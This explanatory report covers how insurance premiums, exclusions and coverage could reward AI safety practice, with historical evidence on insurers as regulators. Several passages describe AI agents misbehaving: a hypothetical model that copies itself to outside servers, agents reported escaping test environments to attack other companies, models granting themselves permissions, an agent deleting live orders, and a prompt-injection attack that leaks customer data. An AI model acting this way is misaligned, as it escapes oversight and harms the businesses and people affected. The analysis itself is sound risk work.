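# Insurance premiums and coverage terms as rewards for adopting AI safety standards

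## How can an insurance policy reward safer practice?

Under an insurance contract, a company pays a fixed annual premium and the insurer pays for certain losses. Insurers often charge less to customers who take precautions. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in an article for the Cato Institute, give the example of Lojack, an anti-theft transmitter that makes a stolen car easier to recover. Car insurers often take 20% off the premium of owners who install one.

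Several researchers and startups want insurers to reward AI companies for safer practice. Under their proposal, a company lets an outside auditor check it against a published safety standard. The insurer rewards only companies that pass, by charging them less, covering more kinds of loss, or agreeing to cover a risk it would otherwise turn away.

Insurers already offer something close to a reward for safer practice. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents that handle customer calls for other businesses, put its agents through more than 5,000 adversarial simulations to earn a certificate called AIUC-1. Insurers then offered a policy covering what the agents do. This account comes from *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), a press release by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup behind the certificate, so some salesmanship is likely.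 It is still informative that the cover came after the certificate.

ElevenLabs is very different from the companies that worry AI safety researchers most. Those are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. A deployer is a business that uses an AI system or offers one to customers, often on another company's model, such as a bank with a chatbot or a software firm that sells an appointment-booking agent. Deployers and frontier developers face different possible losses. A typical claim against a deployer might come from a customer who acted on bad advice. For a developer, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Most of the evidence on AI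 insurance concerns deployers and may not apply to frontier developers.

### The terms of a policy

Suppose a firm that sells an AI bookkeeping agent pays a premium of $50,000 a year for an insurance policy. The insurer will pay up to $5 million (the limit), and the firm pays the first $100,000 of any loss (the deductible). If the agent makes a $2 million error in a client's accounts, the firm pays $100,000 and the insurer pays $1.9 million. If the error costs $8 million, the insurer pays $5 million and the firm pays the remaining $3 million, which includes its deductible. The policy may also contain an exclusion, a clause that says the insurer won't cover a certain kind of loss. If it excluded copyright claims, the firm would have to pay for those itself.

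An underwriter is the person or firm that decides whether to insure a customer, on what terms and at what price. The underwriter for the bookkeeping policy might read the AI agent's test results, ask for a human check on large payments, and refuse coverage if the customer won't add one.

Underwriters face two old problems, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else pays for the loss. For example, the bookkeeping firm might skip a round of testing because the insurer now bears most of the cost of a mistake. Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier customers to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones, so firms that know their AI agents are unreliable will be the most eager to buy.

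The standard objection to using insurance as a safety tool is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. *Outsourcing regulation*, a 2012 law review article by Ben-Shahar and Logue, argues that insurers can reduce this problem because they know a lot about which precautions work and lose money when customers are careless. Scholars still dispute how often insurers do this in practice.

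### What a precaution is worth

Klein (2005), in *A Regulator's Introduction to the Insurance Industry*, a textbook for US insurance regulators, starts from the expected loss: the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A premium equal to that figure would leave the insurer nothing for expenses or profit, so insurers add a percentage on top, called the loading. They also load for uncertainty, and a new technology with little claims history gives them plenty of it. In its simplest form:

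premium = probability of a claim × amount the insurer pays × (1 + loading)

If an AI company has a 1% chance each year of a $100 million claim, and its policy would pay all of it, the expected loss is $1 million a year. With a 30% loading, the annual premium is $1.3 million. If the company then adopts a precaution that halves the chance of the claim, the expected loss falls to $500,000 and the premium to $650,000, which saves the company $650,000 a year.

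Without insurance, the same precaution would save the company $500,000 a year in expected losses. With insurance at a fixed $1.3 million whatever the company does, the precaution would save it nothing, which is moral hazard. The discount restores the incentive that a fixed premium would remove, and makes it slightly stronger than it would be without insurance because the loading shrinks too.

In an article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue compare premiums that vary with how careful the policyholder is to a tax on harmful activity. An insurer only has to adjust the premium for a measure, whereas a regulator usually has to decide whether everyone must adopt it. Companies that can adopt the precaution for less than $650,000 will do so, and the rest will keep paying the higher premium.

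The formula depends on the amount the insurer pays, not on the total damage. Suppose the accident would cause $1 billion of harm and the limit is still $100 million. Halving its probability now prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, but the discount is still $650,000. For accidents much larger than the limit, premium discounts alone will reward precautions at a fraction of their value to the public.

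### When the insurer cannot check

This assumes the underwriter knows which companies took the precaution. Suppose instead that 100 companies buy the $100 million policy, half have taken the precaution, and the insurer cannot tell which half. The average expected loss is $750,000, so with the same loading everyone pays $975,000. Careful companies pay $325,000 more than their risk warrants, and careless ones pay $325,000 less.

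Sharing the premium across a pool nearly eliminates each company's incentive to adopt the precaution. If one more company adopts it, the pool's total premium falls by $650,000, but the saving is split equally among all 100 members, so that company saves only $6,500.

Then the careful companies may start to leave, since they are paying $975,000 to insure an expected loss of $500,000. If they all leave, each remaining company pays $975,000 but has expected claims of $1 million a year, so the insurer has to raise the price to $1.3 million. Klein describes the extreme case, in which the pool shrinks to an ever riskier group and finally collapses.

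An audited standard can solve this problem. A careful company in the pool would save $325,000 a year by proving that it is careful, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for a credible audit. As certified companies move to the lower price, the price for everyone else rises towards $1.3 million, which gives careful companies that have put off an audit more reason to get one. But if a careless company can pass by filling in a form, the insurer can't use the certificate to identify careful companies and goes back to charging the average.

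An insurer can also make money without solving the problem. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that underwriters can price a whole group of customers well enough from crude facts such as company size, economic sector and scale of deployment. Premiums set this way rise as a company deploys more AI, which may limit how much it deploys but gives it no reason to deploy more carefully. Trout, who works for AIUC and did this research before joining, considers even this crude effect useful. But it is much weaker than the original proposal, and a profitable AI insurance market would not by itself show that insurers are rewarding safety.

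### The other levers

Price gets most of the attention, but insurers have several other ways to influence a customer. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, sort them into seven activities, including advice on preventing losses, safety research and lobbying for public rules. The ones that bear directly on a single policyholder are these:

| Lever | What the insurer does | Before or after a loss |
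|---|---|---|
| Price | Charges less for a verified precaution | Before |
| Deductible | Leaves the first part of the loss with the company | Fixed before, paid after |
| Limit | Offers more cover to safer companies, less to others | Fixed before, felt after |
| Exclusions | Removes certain kinds of loss from cover | Written before, applied after |
| Conditions of cover | Requires a safeguard or certificate | Before, with checks after a claim |
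| Monitoring | Watches the company or its systems during the policy | Before |
| Refusal to insure | Declines to sell or renew | Before |
| Refusal to pay | Rejects a claim if the company broke the terms or misstated its risk | After |

The split is less strict than the table suggests, since a company that expects to pay a deductible has a reason to take care beforehand. Unlike discounts, deductibles work even when the insurer cannot observe the company's precautions. With a $10 million deductible on the $100 million claim, the precaution that halves the claim's probability saves the company $50,000 a year in expected deductible payments, without an audit. In exchange, the company gives up some protection. Limits and exclusions work the same way, but they leave the company exposed to the largest losses or to particular kinds of loss.

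Monitoring matters more for AI than for, say, a warehouse, because a model can change after the policy starts. Mondaq's *Why Continuous Monitoring Will Define AI Insurance* predicts that insurers may come to treat it as a minimum requirement. A company that keeps no record of its system's errors or changes in behaviour would face a larger deductible, a lower limit or no policy. The forecast comes from a law firm that advises insurers, and underwriters would still have to learn to tell good monitoring from bad.

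Investigating every applicant in depth would be very expensive for an insurer. Ben-Shahar and Logue, writing for the Cato Institute, describe a cheaper approach in which the insurer accepts most answers on the application form and investigates only the few customers who later make a claim. If one of them misstated something important and the insurer relied on it, the insurer can cancel the policy and pay nothing. The threat of losing coverage makes other customers answer more honestly.

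Insurance can also discourage companies from recording safety problems. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could add force to a voluntary industry agreement on AI controls. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Sacks said an insurer could in some circumstances use an internally reported safety issue to deny directors' and officers' cover, which protects executives from personal liability. Executives who fear losing that cover might fix the issue, but they might also prefer that nobody write it down. Baker and Swedloff retell a story from this same line of insurance, in which an insurer's staff mailed a customer detailed recommendations for avoiding lawsuits and the customer sent them back because it did not want them in its files.

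### Four conditions for the reward

For any of this to change what an AI company does, four things have to be true at once.

The reward depends on the company having to bear the loss if it had no insurance. Liability insurers pay what their customer owes, so if no court would hold a developer responsible for some harm, the expected claim is zero and so is the discount for preventing it. A company can also be judgment-proof, or unable to pay what a court could award. If it has $20 million in assets and faces a possible $100 million claim, it can lose only $20 million, and halving a 1% annual chance of that loss is worth $100,000 a year. Under a policy for the full amount, the same precaution would be worth $650,000. But the company has little reason to buy that policy, since it would be paying to insure $80 million it could never have paid. This is why Trout thinks governments would have to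 require the cover.

A company would also have to want the cover and be able to get it. Smaller deployers often do want it. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe vendors that need insurance to win contracts with large businesses and must install safeguards to get it. (All three worked for or with AIUC, which sells this service, but the incentive they describe is plausible.) For the largest developers, the problem is supply. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that they would buy billions of dollars of cover but that at such a scale "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth", according to the article in the Hindustan Times. Anthropic warns investors in the registration statement for its planned share listing that it may be unable to insure certain AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, as quoted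 in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. A rich company can instead use a captive, which NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, defines in its *Glossary of Insurance Terms* as an insurer that a parent firm sets up to cover the parent's own risks. Any discount from the captive would come out of the parent's own money.

The third requirement is proof of safer practice, and the insurer must be willing to act on it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs an institute that promotes independent AI audits. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he suggests that insurers working with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could demand such audits. But insurers do not always use their power. Baker and Swedloff report that insurers selling directors' and officers' cover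 to public companies gave no discounts for specific precautions, although the researchers found no legal rule against it.

Finally, the company has to gain more than the precaution costs. If the safeguard in the worked example costs $400,000 a year and the audit $100,000, a $650,000 discount leaves the company $150,000 better off. If the safeguard means holding back a profitable model for a month, the discount may be far less than the lost profit. The discount also can't exceed the $1.3 million premium the company was paying. Being refused insurance can cost a company far more than its premium, for example if it loses a $10 million contract because it has no proof of cover. That pressure falls mainly on smaller companies whose customers insist on insurance.

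## Which AI losses can be insured today?

Many businesses that use AI already have some insurance against its mistakes, under policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses. This is called silent coverage, and whether a claim is paid depends on how an insurer or a court interprets wording written for other risks.

Suppose a software firm sells clinics an AI agent that books appointments and sends patients instructions. The agent mixes up two records and texts one patient the other's medication advice. The patient follows it and falls ill, the other patient's medical details are leaked, and the clinic wants its money back. Three of the firm's ordinary policies might pay. Its general liability policy covers injury to outsiders, which could include the sick patient. Its cyber policy covers data breaches, which could include the leaked details. Its technology errors and omissions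 policy, a form of professional liability insurance for companies that sell software, could cover the clinic's complaint that the product didn't work.

According to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, coverage usually depends much more on the legal nature of the claim than on the technology behind it. The same accident can also fall outside all three policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* points out that insurers can use older exclusions that have nothing to do with AI. If the general liability policy excludes professional services and the technology policy excludes bodily injury, the sick patient's claim may not be covered by any of them.

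The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is silent, according to the Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, which doesn't explain how Aon reached the figure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the vast majority of AI agent risk is silent, but three of its co-authors work for Aon, so it is hardly independent confirmation. The share is probably still large, since most policies that name AI are only a year or two old.

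Silent coverage gives companies almost no reward for safer AI, because an insurer that never asked about a company's AI booking agent can't charge less when the company tests it. A few underwriters have started asking about AI. The insurer Beazley now requires applicants for cover to answer structured questions about AI governance, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

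Insurers faced the same problem earlier with cyberattacks, which caused losses under property and liability policies that nobody had priced for them. In July 2019 Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace, ordered its insurers to expressly grant or exclude cyber cover in every policy, starting with property damage, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026). Trout and colleagues want Lloyd's or the UK's insurance regulator to set a similar deadline for AI. US insurers have begun clarifying their AI coverage without a deadline, mostly by preparing exclusions.

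### Exclusions on file and exclusions in use

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for much of the US market. Its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026, and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of them. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation and some privacy and copyright claims) from a general liability policy when the harm arises out of generative AI. Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. A third form, CG 35 08, excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers products already sold and work already finished.

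In the clinic example, CG 40 47 would remove the software firm's general liability cover for the sick patient's claim. CG 40 48 would leave that cover in place, but the insurer wouldn't pay if a patient sued for defamation over something the agent wrote.

The words "arising out of" make the exclusions broad. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's guide, describes an error in an AI-assisted drawing that contributes to a structural failure. Even if the project's staff reviewed and approved the drawing, the insurer may argue that generative AI caused the loss and refuse to pay. Contractors who check every AI drawing could therefore lose the same cover as those who check none.

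W. R. Berkley, another US insurer, has written a broader exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. The exclusion applies to any use or development of AI, and even to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from an AI system.

The number of insurers using these clauses is harder to establish. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, appears to describe the same count in more detail, but gives 2,369 as the number already in force. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 filing records in total in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to July 31. Those records also include other kinds of policy, such as umbrella and errors and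 omissions cover.

Neither number is a count of policies. US insurers generally file new wording with state regulators before they use it, and once a filing is in force, the insurer can add the exclusion to policies in that state. One insurer can create dozens of records by filing in dozens of states. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. CSIS also cites a report in The Information that state regulators approved over 80% of the requests.

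Some of these insurers may never use the exclusions they filed. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. An AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to add some version of them to most kinds of policy quickly, but notes that an insurer with aggressive exclusions may lose customers to one without them.

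Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, is pressing insurers not to exclude AI from their policies. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's brokerage arm, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that increased uncertainty and disputes. According to the Wall Street Journal, which saw the letter, Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer imposes AI exclusions. On an earnings call reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), Studer argued that much AI risk is an existing risk in a new form, and that it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. He accepted that other AI risks expose gaps in existing products and that some may be entirely new.

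Marsh represents insurance buyers, so its objection is unsurprising, but the structural failure described above supports it. If AI contributes a little to most drawings, emails and invoices, a broad exclusion could remove much of the coverage a business thought it had bought. Lam answers that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". That is a fair point about customers whose AI use is unusually risky, but a less convincing reason to exclude every accident in which somebody used a chatbot.

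An exclusion, like a deductible, gives the company a reason to prevent its own AI losses, but the insurer no longer has a reason to find out which precautions work. CSIS calls this regulating "by withdrawal" and worries that companies will respond by using less AI.

### Policies that name AI

Affirmative coverage names AI losses and says they are insured. There is demand for it: in a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI risks, according to TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*. (This is a different 90% from Aon's estimate of silent risk.)

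*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison of the products on sale. The table below draws mainly on its catalogue and includes a coverage limit where the paper or the insurer states one.

| Seller | Typical buyer | What triggers payment | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | AI vendors that guarantee their product's performance | The model performs worse than the vendor promised | Up to $50 million |
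| Armilla | Businesses whose technology policies under-insure their AI | Liability from a model error or agent failure | $25 million |
| Testudo | Mid-sized businesses | AI liability, including for hallucinations | – |
| AXA XL | Companies buying its cyber policy | Generative AI losses named in an added clause | – |
| AIUC | Companies whose AI agents have been through its audit | An agent's hallucination, copyright infringement or data leak | $50 million |
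| HSB, part of Munich Re | Small businesses | Injury, property damage or advertising claims caused by AI | – |

Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a different kind of cover, which insures a vendor's promise to its customers that an AI system will reach a certain level of accuracy. The main danger is drift, in which a model gets worse as conditions change from those in its training data. A bank whose fraud detector starts missing fraud could collect from the vendor without proving negligence.

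The rest mostly resemble ordinary liability insurance. Armilla, Testudo and AIUC are managing general agents, which design and sell policies but rely on larger insurers to carry the risk. They need those insurers' agreement before they can offer a higher limit or more generous terms.

Two insurers have begun to fill the gaps that exclusions open. In March 2026 HSB launched a policy that covers the same three kinds of harm that CG 40 47 excludes. HSB's examples, as reported by AI Central, include an AI-controlled heating system that makes a floor slippery and a chatbot's installation guide that leads to water damage. In June CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing product lines, according to CSIS. A customer of either company could have an AI exclusion in one policy and AI cover in another.

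Some businesses cannot replace the AI cover that their policies exclude. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage found no standalone product from state-licensed insurers that would replace it for contractors. When ISO excluded cyber risk in the same way, separate cyber policies were already on sale.

Coverage limits are small, at most $25 million to $50 million per customer according to CSIS. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI-written search summary falsely said the state was suing it. Even a $50 million policy would cover less than half of that.

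Exclusions are harder to compare than limits because insurers generally don't publish their finished contracts, but Bloomberg Law describes two. Some AI policies cover a model only if the customer declared it in advance and uses it for the declared purpose. This could encourage customers to keep an accurate list of their AI systems, but a customer that replaces its model halfway through the year might lose its cover without noticing. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Read strictly, this exclusion could rule out cover for most products built on large language models, since even their developers can't fully explain what they do.

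Apart from AIUC's policy, one product comes close to directly rewarding customers for meeting a standard. The insurer QBE offers to cover fines under the EU's AI Act, but AI Central reports that customers must first show they comply with the Act's governance rules. These two products are exceptions, since most policies still don't mention AI.

### Fifty-five ways to lose money

Leung and colleagues also tried to map which AI threats insurance covers. They compared 55 threats, from hallucination to deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance items: 14 that offer AI cover, 6 traditional kinds of policy, and 6 exclusions or groups of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position, using insurers' websites, regulatory filings and trade press. They used language models to find sources and check consistency, but made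 the final decisions themselves.

The study found no clear public position for 969 of the combinations. It coded 243 of the other 461 (52.7%) as affirmative, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. Several insurers offer cover for each of hallucination, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive data, drift and bias. No insurer offers affirmative cover for "shadow AI", in which employees use AI tools without their employer's approval. AI-washing, or lying to investors about a company's AI, also has no affirmative cover, but insurance has never covered deliberate lies.

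The 52.7% does not contradict Aon's estimate that over 90% of insured AI risk is silent, because the two figures measure different things. Leung and colleagues give a new endorsement from one insurer the same weight as the entire cyber insurance market. Aon's estimate concerns the amount of risk, most of which falls under a few types of traditional policy that millions of businesses already own. Aon's figure is the better guide to what businesses have today, although its basis is unclear.

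The researchers also call the 52.7% an upper bound, because they counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract might exclude it. They coded exclusions cautiously too, counting only 3 threats as excluded by the Verisk forms, compared with 39 for one of Berkley's. A literal reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more.

The threats that the most products cover aren't necessarily the ones with the most recorded incidents. Leung and colleagues cite a companion paper, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, that matched the 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products cover drift, which had no recorded incidents, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Some of this mismatch may come from the data, because news outlets rarely report that a model is slowly getting worse but do report a faked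 video call that costs a company millions.

The researchers worry most about a fault in a model that thousands of businesses share. This would cause a correlated loss, in which many customers claim at once from a single cause, so the insurer can't rely on premiums from most customers to pay the claims of a few. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind over 80% of deployments. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a failure upstream, according to AI Central. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this risk across many customers. Even Trout and colleagues, who want far more AI insurance, advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now.

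This limits what premiums can reward. A clinic or a software firm can test its own agent and restrict the agent's actions, but it can do little about a fault in the model it rents except keep a second supplier ready.

### When the intruder is an AI agent

Saini recounts that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks on other companies without being instructed to. Insurers wrote cyber policies with human hackers in mind, and a typical policy pays when someone gains unauthorized access to a computer system. Whether an AI agent's actions meet that condition depends on what the agent did and whose agent it was.

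Coverage is clearest when an outside AI agent breaks into a company's network. Nobody at the company authorized its access, so the victim's cyber policy would probably pay. Coverage is less certain if the policy requires a malicious person, because the insurer could argue that the developer's staff never intended an attack and the agent isn't a person.

Suppose a retailer gives its own AI agent access to its order database to remove duplicates. The agent also deletes live orders, which halts sales for two days. Because the agent had a valid login, the retailer may struggle to show unauthorized access. A liability policy wouldn't help, because the loss is the retailer's own and nobody has sued. Saini notes that agents sometimes cause harm with permissions their owners gave them, which leaves it unclear whether policies cover the resulting disruption.

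Prompt injection falls between these cases. An attacker hides instructions in an email, and a company's AI agent reads them and sends the attacker customer data. The attacker is a human criminal but never logged in to anything. Leung and colleagues cite this as an example of silent coverage, since insurers and customers could reasonably disagree about whether it counts as unauthorized access.

The developer of a rogue agent has a different problem, because the victims may sue it. Liability policies normally exclude harm that the policyholder intended. The developer could say that it didn't intend the harm, but the insurer might reply that the developer knew its models behaved this way. In a disclosure quoted by Bloomberg Law, Anthropic tells investors that models have been observed getting around network restrictions and "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". Insurers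 could also invoke ordinary cyber and data exclusions in the developer's other policies. Verisk is considering another optional exclusion for AI agents, according to the Wall Street Journal.

Cyber insurers may well adapt. Leung and colleagues note that cyber insurance has expanded to cover new kinds of attack, such as ransomware, and they expect it to remain the main cover for many AI incidents. According to Fenwick, some insurers have already added clauses confirming that they cover deepfake fraud and AI-driven cyberattacks. The old wording fits these cases fairly well because a person is using AI to do harm, but it fits much less well when an AI agent attacks without instruction or does damage with its own valid login.

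A policy's wording also affects which precautions the insurer has reason to reward. If a policy pays only for break-ins, the insurer gains when customers keep intruders out but not when they restrict their own agents. Leung and colleagues discuss one such restriction, which addresses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, read content from untrusted sources, and send messages to the outside world. Filters stop about 95% of known attacks, but the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three abilities. An underwriter could check whether a customer has done this by asking a few questions. Leung and colleagues found no public product that appeared to charge less for this precaution, and they recommend that insurers consider it when choosing customers and setting conditions of cover.

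## When has insurance made policyholders more careful?

AI insurance is too new to have much of a record, but insurers have spent decades trying to make employers, doctors, drivers and police officers more careful. Scholars disagree about how often they have succeeded.

In a 2012 article, the optimists Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that private insurers sometimes have better information than the government and could create better incentives. In their Cato Institute article, they explain that a government agency often inspects only a small sample of the companies it oversees and, unlike an insurer, doesn't lose money when it misjudges a risk. An insurer also handles far more accidents than any one customer, so it can better judge whether a sprinkler system, for example, is worth its cost.

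An insurer benefits from fewer accidents, even though accidents are the reason people buy insurance. Once a customer has paid the year's premium, the insurer saves money on every claim that doesn't happen. Insurers also compete on price, and requiring precautions can let them charge less. Suppose a precaution costs a factory $10,000 a year and cuts its expected claims by $30,000. An insurer that requires the precaution can lower the premium by $20,000, which leaves the factory and the insurer each $10,000 a year better off.

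The optimists' best evidence comes from workers' compensation insurance, which US employers buy to cover injuries at work regardless of fault. Insurers adjust an employer's premium according to its past claims, a practice called experience rating. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite "some direct evidence" that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Size plausibly matters because a firm with ten workers can go years without an injury however careless it is, so the insurer can learn very little from its claims history.

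Ben-Shahar and Logue give many other examples of insurers rewarding precautions. Florida home insurers give substantial discounts for storm shutters and for metal clips that hold the roof on in a hurricane. Insurers that cover manufacturers review product designs, quality controls and warning labels. These examples show that insurers try to prevent losses, but they don't show how many homeowners would have bought shutters without the discount.

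### The case against insurers as regulators

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose 2022 critique Trout discusses, call the optimists' view the "regulation thesis". They accept that insurers fight moral hazard, but they object that insurance created it, so an insurer that reduces it may only be limiting harm it caused.

For example, a chemical company with no insurance might inspect its storage tanks 12 times a year, then cut back to 7 once it is insured. If the insurer then offers a discount to customers that inspect 10 times, the company might increase its inspections to 10. The insurer could truthfully advertise that the discount added three inspections, but the company would still inspect its tanks less often than it did without insurance.

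Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that insurance deserves no credit for the care that deductibles encourage, because a deductible is just a part of the loss that the customer hasn't insured. Trout thinks they have a point but replies that even a small deductible can have an outsized effect on behaviour.

They also doubt that competition helps as much as the optimists think. If one insurer spends $200,000 teaching a customer to prevent fires, a rival that spent nothing can offer the newly safer customer a lower price next year. Some of the benefit may also go to neighbouring buildings that other companies insure. Each insurer therefore has a reason to spend less on prevention than would be worthwhile for insurers as a group.

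In the most damaging examples, insurers reduce lawsuits without reducing harm. Trout cites a 2015 study by Shauhin Talesh of employers' insurance against discrimination claims. Talesh found that insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits and did much less to promote a healthy workplace. A company can also reduce its liability by destroying records of its own negligence, and its insurer may benefit from that as much as from a real improvement in safety.

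Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat go further in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), arguing that insurers as a group can profit from a more dangerous world, because more danger means more demand for insurance, and that they could lobby accordingly. Trout notes that other scholars dispute this. The argument also fits poorly with the record of US car insurers, which lobbied the government to make airbags mandatory.

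The two sides disagree about how often insurance reduces harm. Trout says nobody disputes that it sometimes does, and even the sceptics agree that specialised insurers can be good at preventing losses.

### Doctors, directors, police and drivers

The Closed Claims Project pooled malpractice claims against anaesthetists and turned them into advice on best practice. Trout and colleagues credit it with helping to cut deaths sharply while making insurance easier to get. Claims pooled from many hospitals can reveal a recurring fatal mistake that a single hospital might see only once in ten years.

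It is hard to know how much of the improvement to credit to the project, because better equipment, drugs and training could also have saved patients. The project is weak evidence for premium discounts, since anaesthetists could follow its advice whatever they paid for insurance. It is better evidence for sharing data, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a similar shared database of AI incidents.

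Directors' and officers' insurance has a much worse record. It pays when, for example, shareholders sue a company's executives over misconduct. Insurers could make executives behave better by charging badly governed companies more or by requiring reforms. But Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006), which Trout cites, that these insurers often fail to take measures that could meaningfully limit misconduct. Insurance has therefore done little to improve executives' behavior, even though the insurers had plenty of money at stake.

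Police insurers appear to try harder to make their policyholders careful. When officers injure someone or make a wrongful arrest, the victim may sue the city, and many cities have insurance for this. Law professor John Rappaport studied these insurers using 29 interviews with people in the industry, among other sources, according to Carrier Management (2016). One insurer told him it had sent representatives incognito to bars where police officers drank, to observe the local police culture. *Law Enforcement and Liability Insurance*, a summary of his research by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, reports that premiums vary between departments and that the police do not treat their insurance as a "blank check" for misconduct.

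Rappaport's interviews are good evidence of what police insurers do, but weaker evidence that misconduct fell. Carrier Management says only that the insurers' measures "may" reduce it. A stronger test would compare similar departments with and without these insurers, or the same departments before and after an insurer intervened.

LPE Project's *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform* argues that police insurers can also make things worse, because they care more about predictable losses than about low ones. If a city pays for about 20 misconduct claims every year, its insurer can set a profitable premium. A major reform might halve the claims, but the insurer can't be sure, so it may prefer that the city change nothing.

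Car insurance provides the clearest measured effect. Some insurers offer drivers a possible discount for letting a device or phone app record how they drive. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied one such program in the United States. According to Trout, they found that safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and that those who did became 30% safer still. The second finding is the important one. If the researchers had only compared monitored drivers with everyone else, they could have concluded that the program made people drive more safely when it had only attracted safer drivers.

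Even this result doesn't fully answer Abraham and Schwarcz. The drivers who became 30% safer already had insurance, so the result compares monitored customers with unmonitored ones and doesn't show how carefully they would have driven without insurance. Trout also cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers bought insurance. The two results can both be true, because insurance may make drivers less careful and monitoring may then reverse some or all of that effect.

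### When prevention outweighs moral hazard

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published in December 2025, Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some cases and fail in others. His employer, AIUC, would benefit from more AI insurance, but he says the company did not fund the research.

In his framework, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses more than offset the moral hazard.

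In the chemical company's case, suppose the ideal number of inspections is 20 a year, because a 21st would cost more than the harm it prevents. The company does 12 without insurance, and would do 7 with insurance if the insurer made no effort. Insurance makes the company safer if the insurer gets the number up to 16, but more dangerous if the insurer only gets it up to 10. If the company had already been doing 20 without insurance, even an excellent insurer could only bring it back to 20.

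Trout uses the term "distortions" for the possible reasons the uninsured company fell short of 20. The table lists the main ones he thinks insurance could correct.

| Distortion | Why the company takes too little care | How an insurer might help |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment-proofness | It can't lose more than it owns | Charges for the larger loss in advance |
| Costly safety research | It pays for the research and rivals copy the results | Funds research that all its customers can use |
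| Shared reputation | Its accident would also hurt its competitors, but it ignores that cost | Holds the whole industry to a minimum standard |
| Financial distress | It cuts safety spending to stay in business | Refuses to insure it below a minimum standard |
| Expected bailout | It thinks the government would pay for a disaster | Makes it pay for some of the risk itself |
| Overconfidence | Its managers treat a small chance of disaster as zero | Estimates the chance and puts a price on it |
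| Short-term management | Its executives expect to leave before anything goes wrong | Turns a distant loss into a cost this year |

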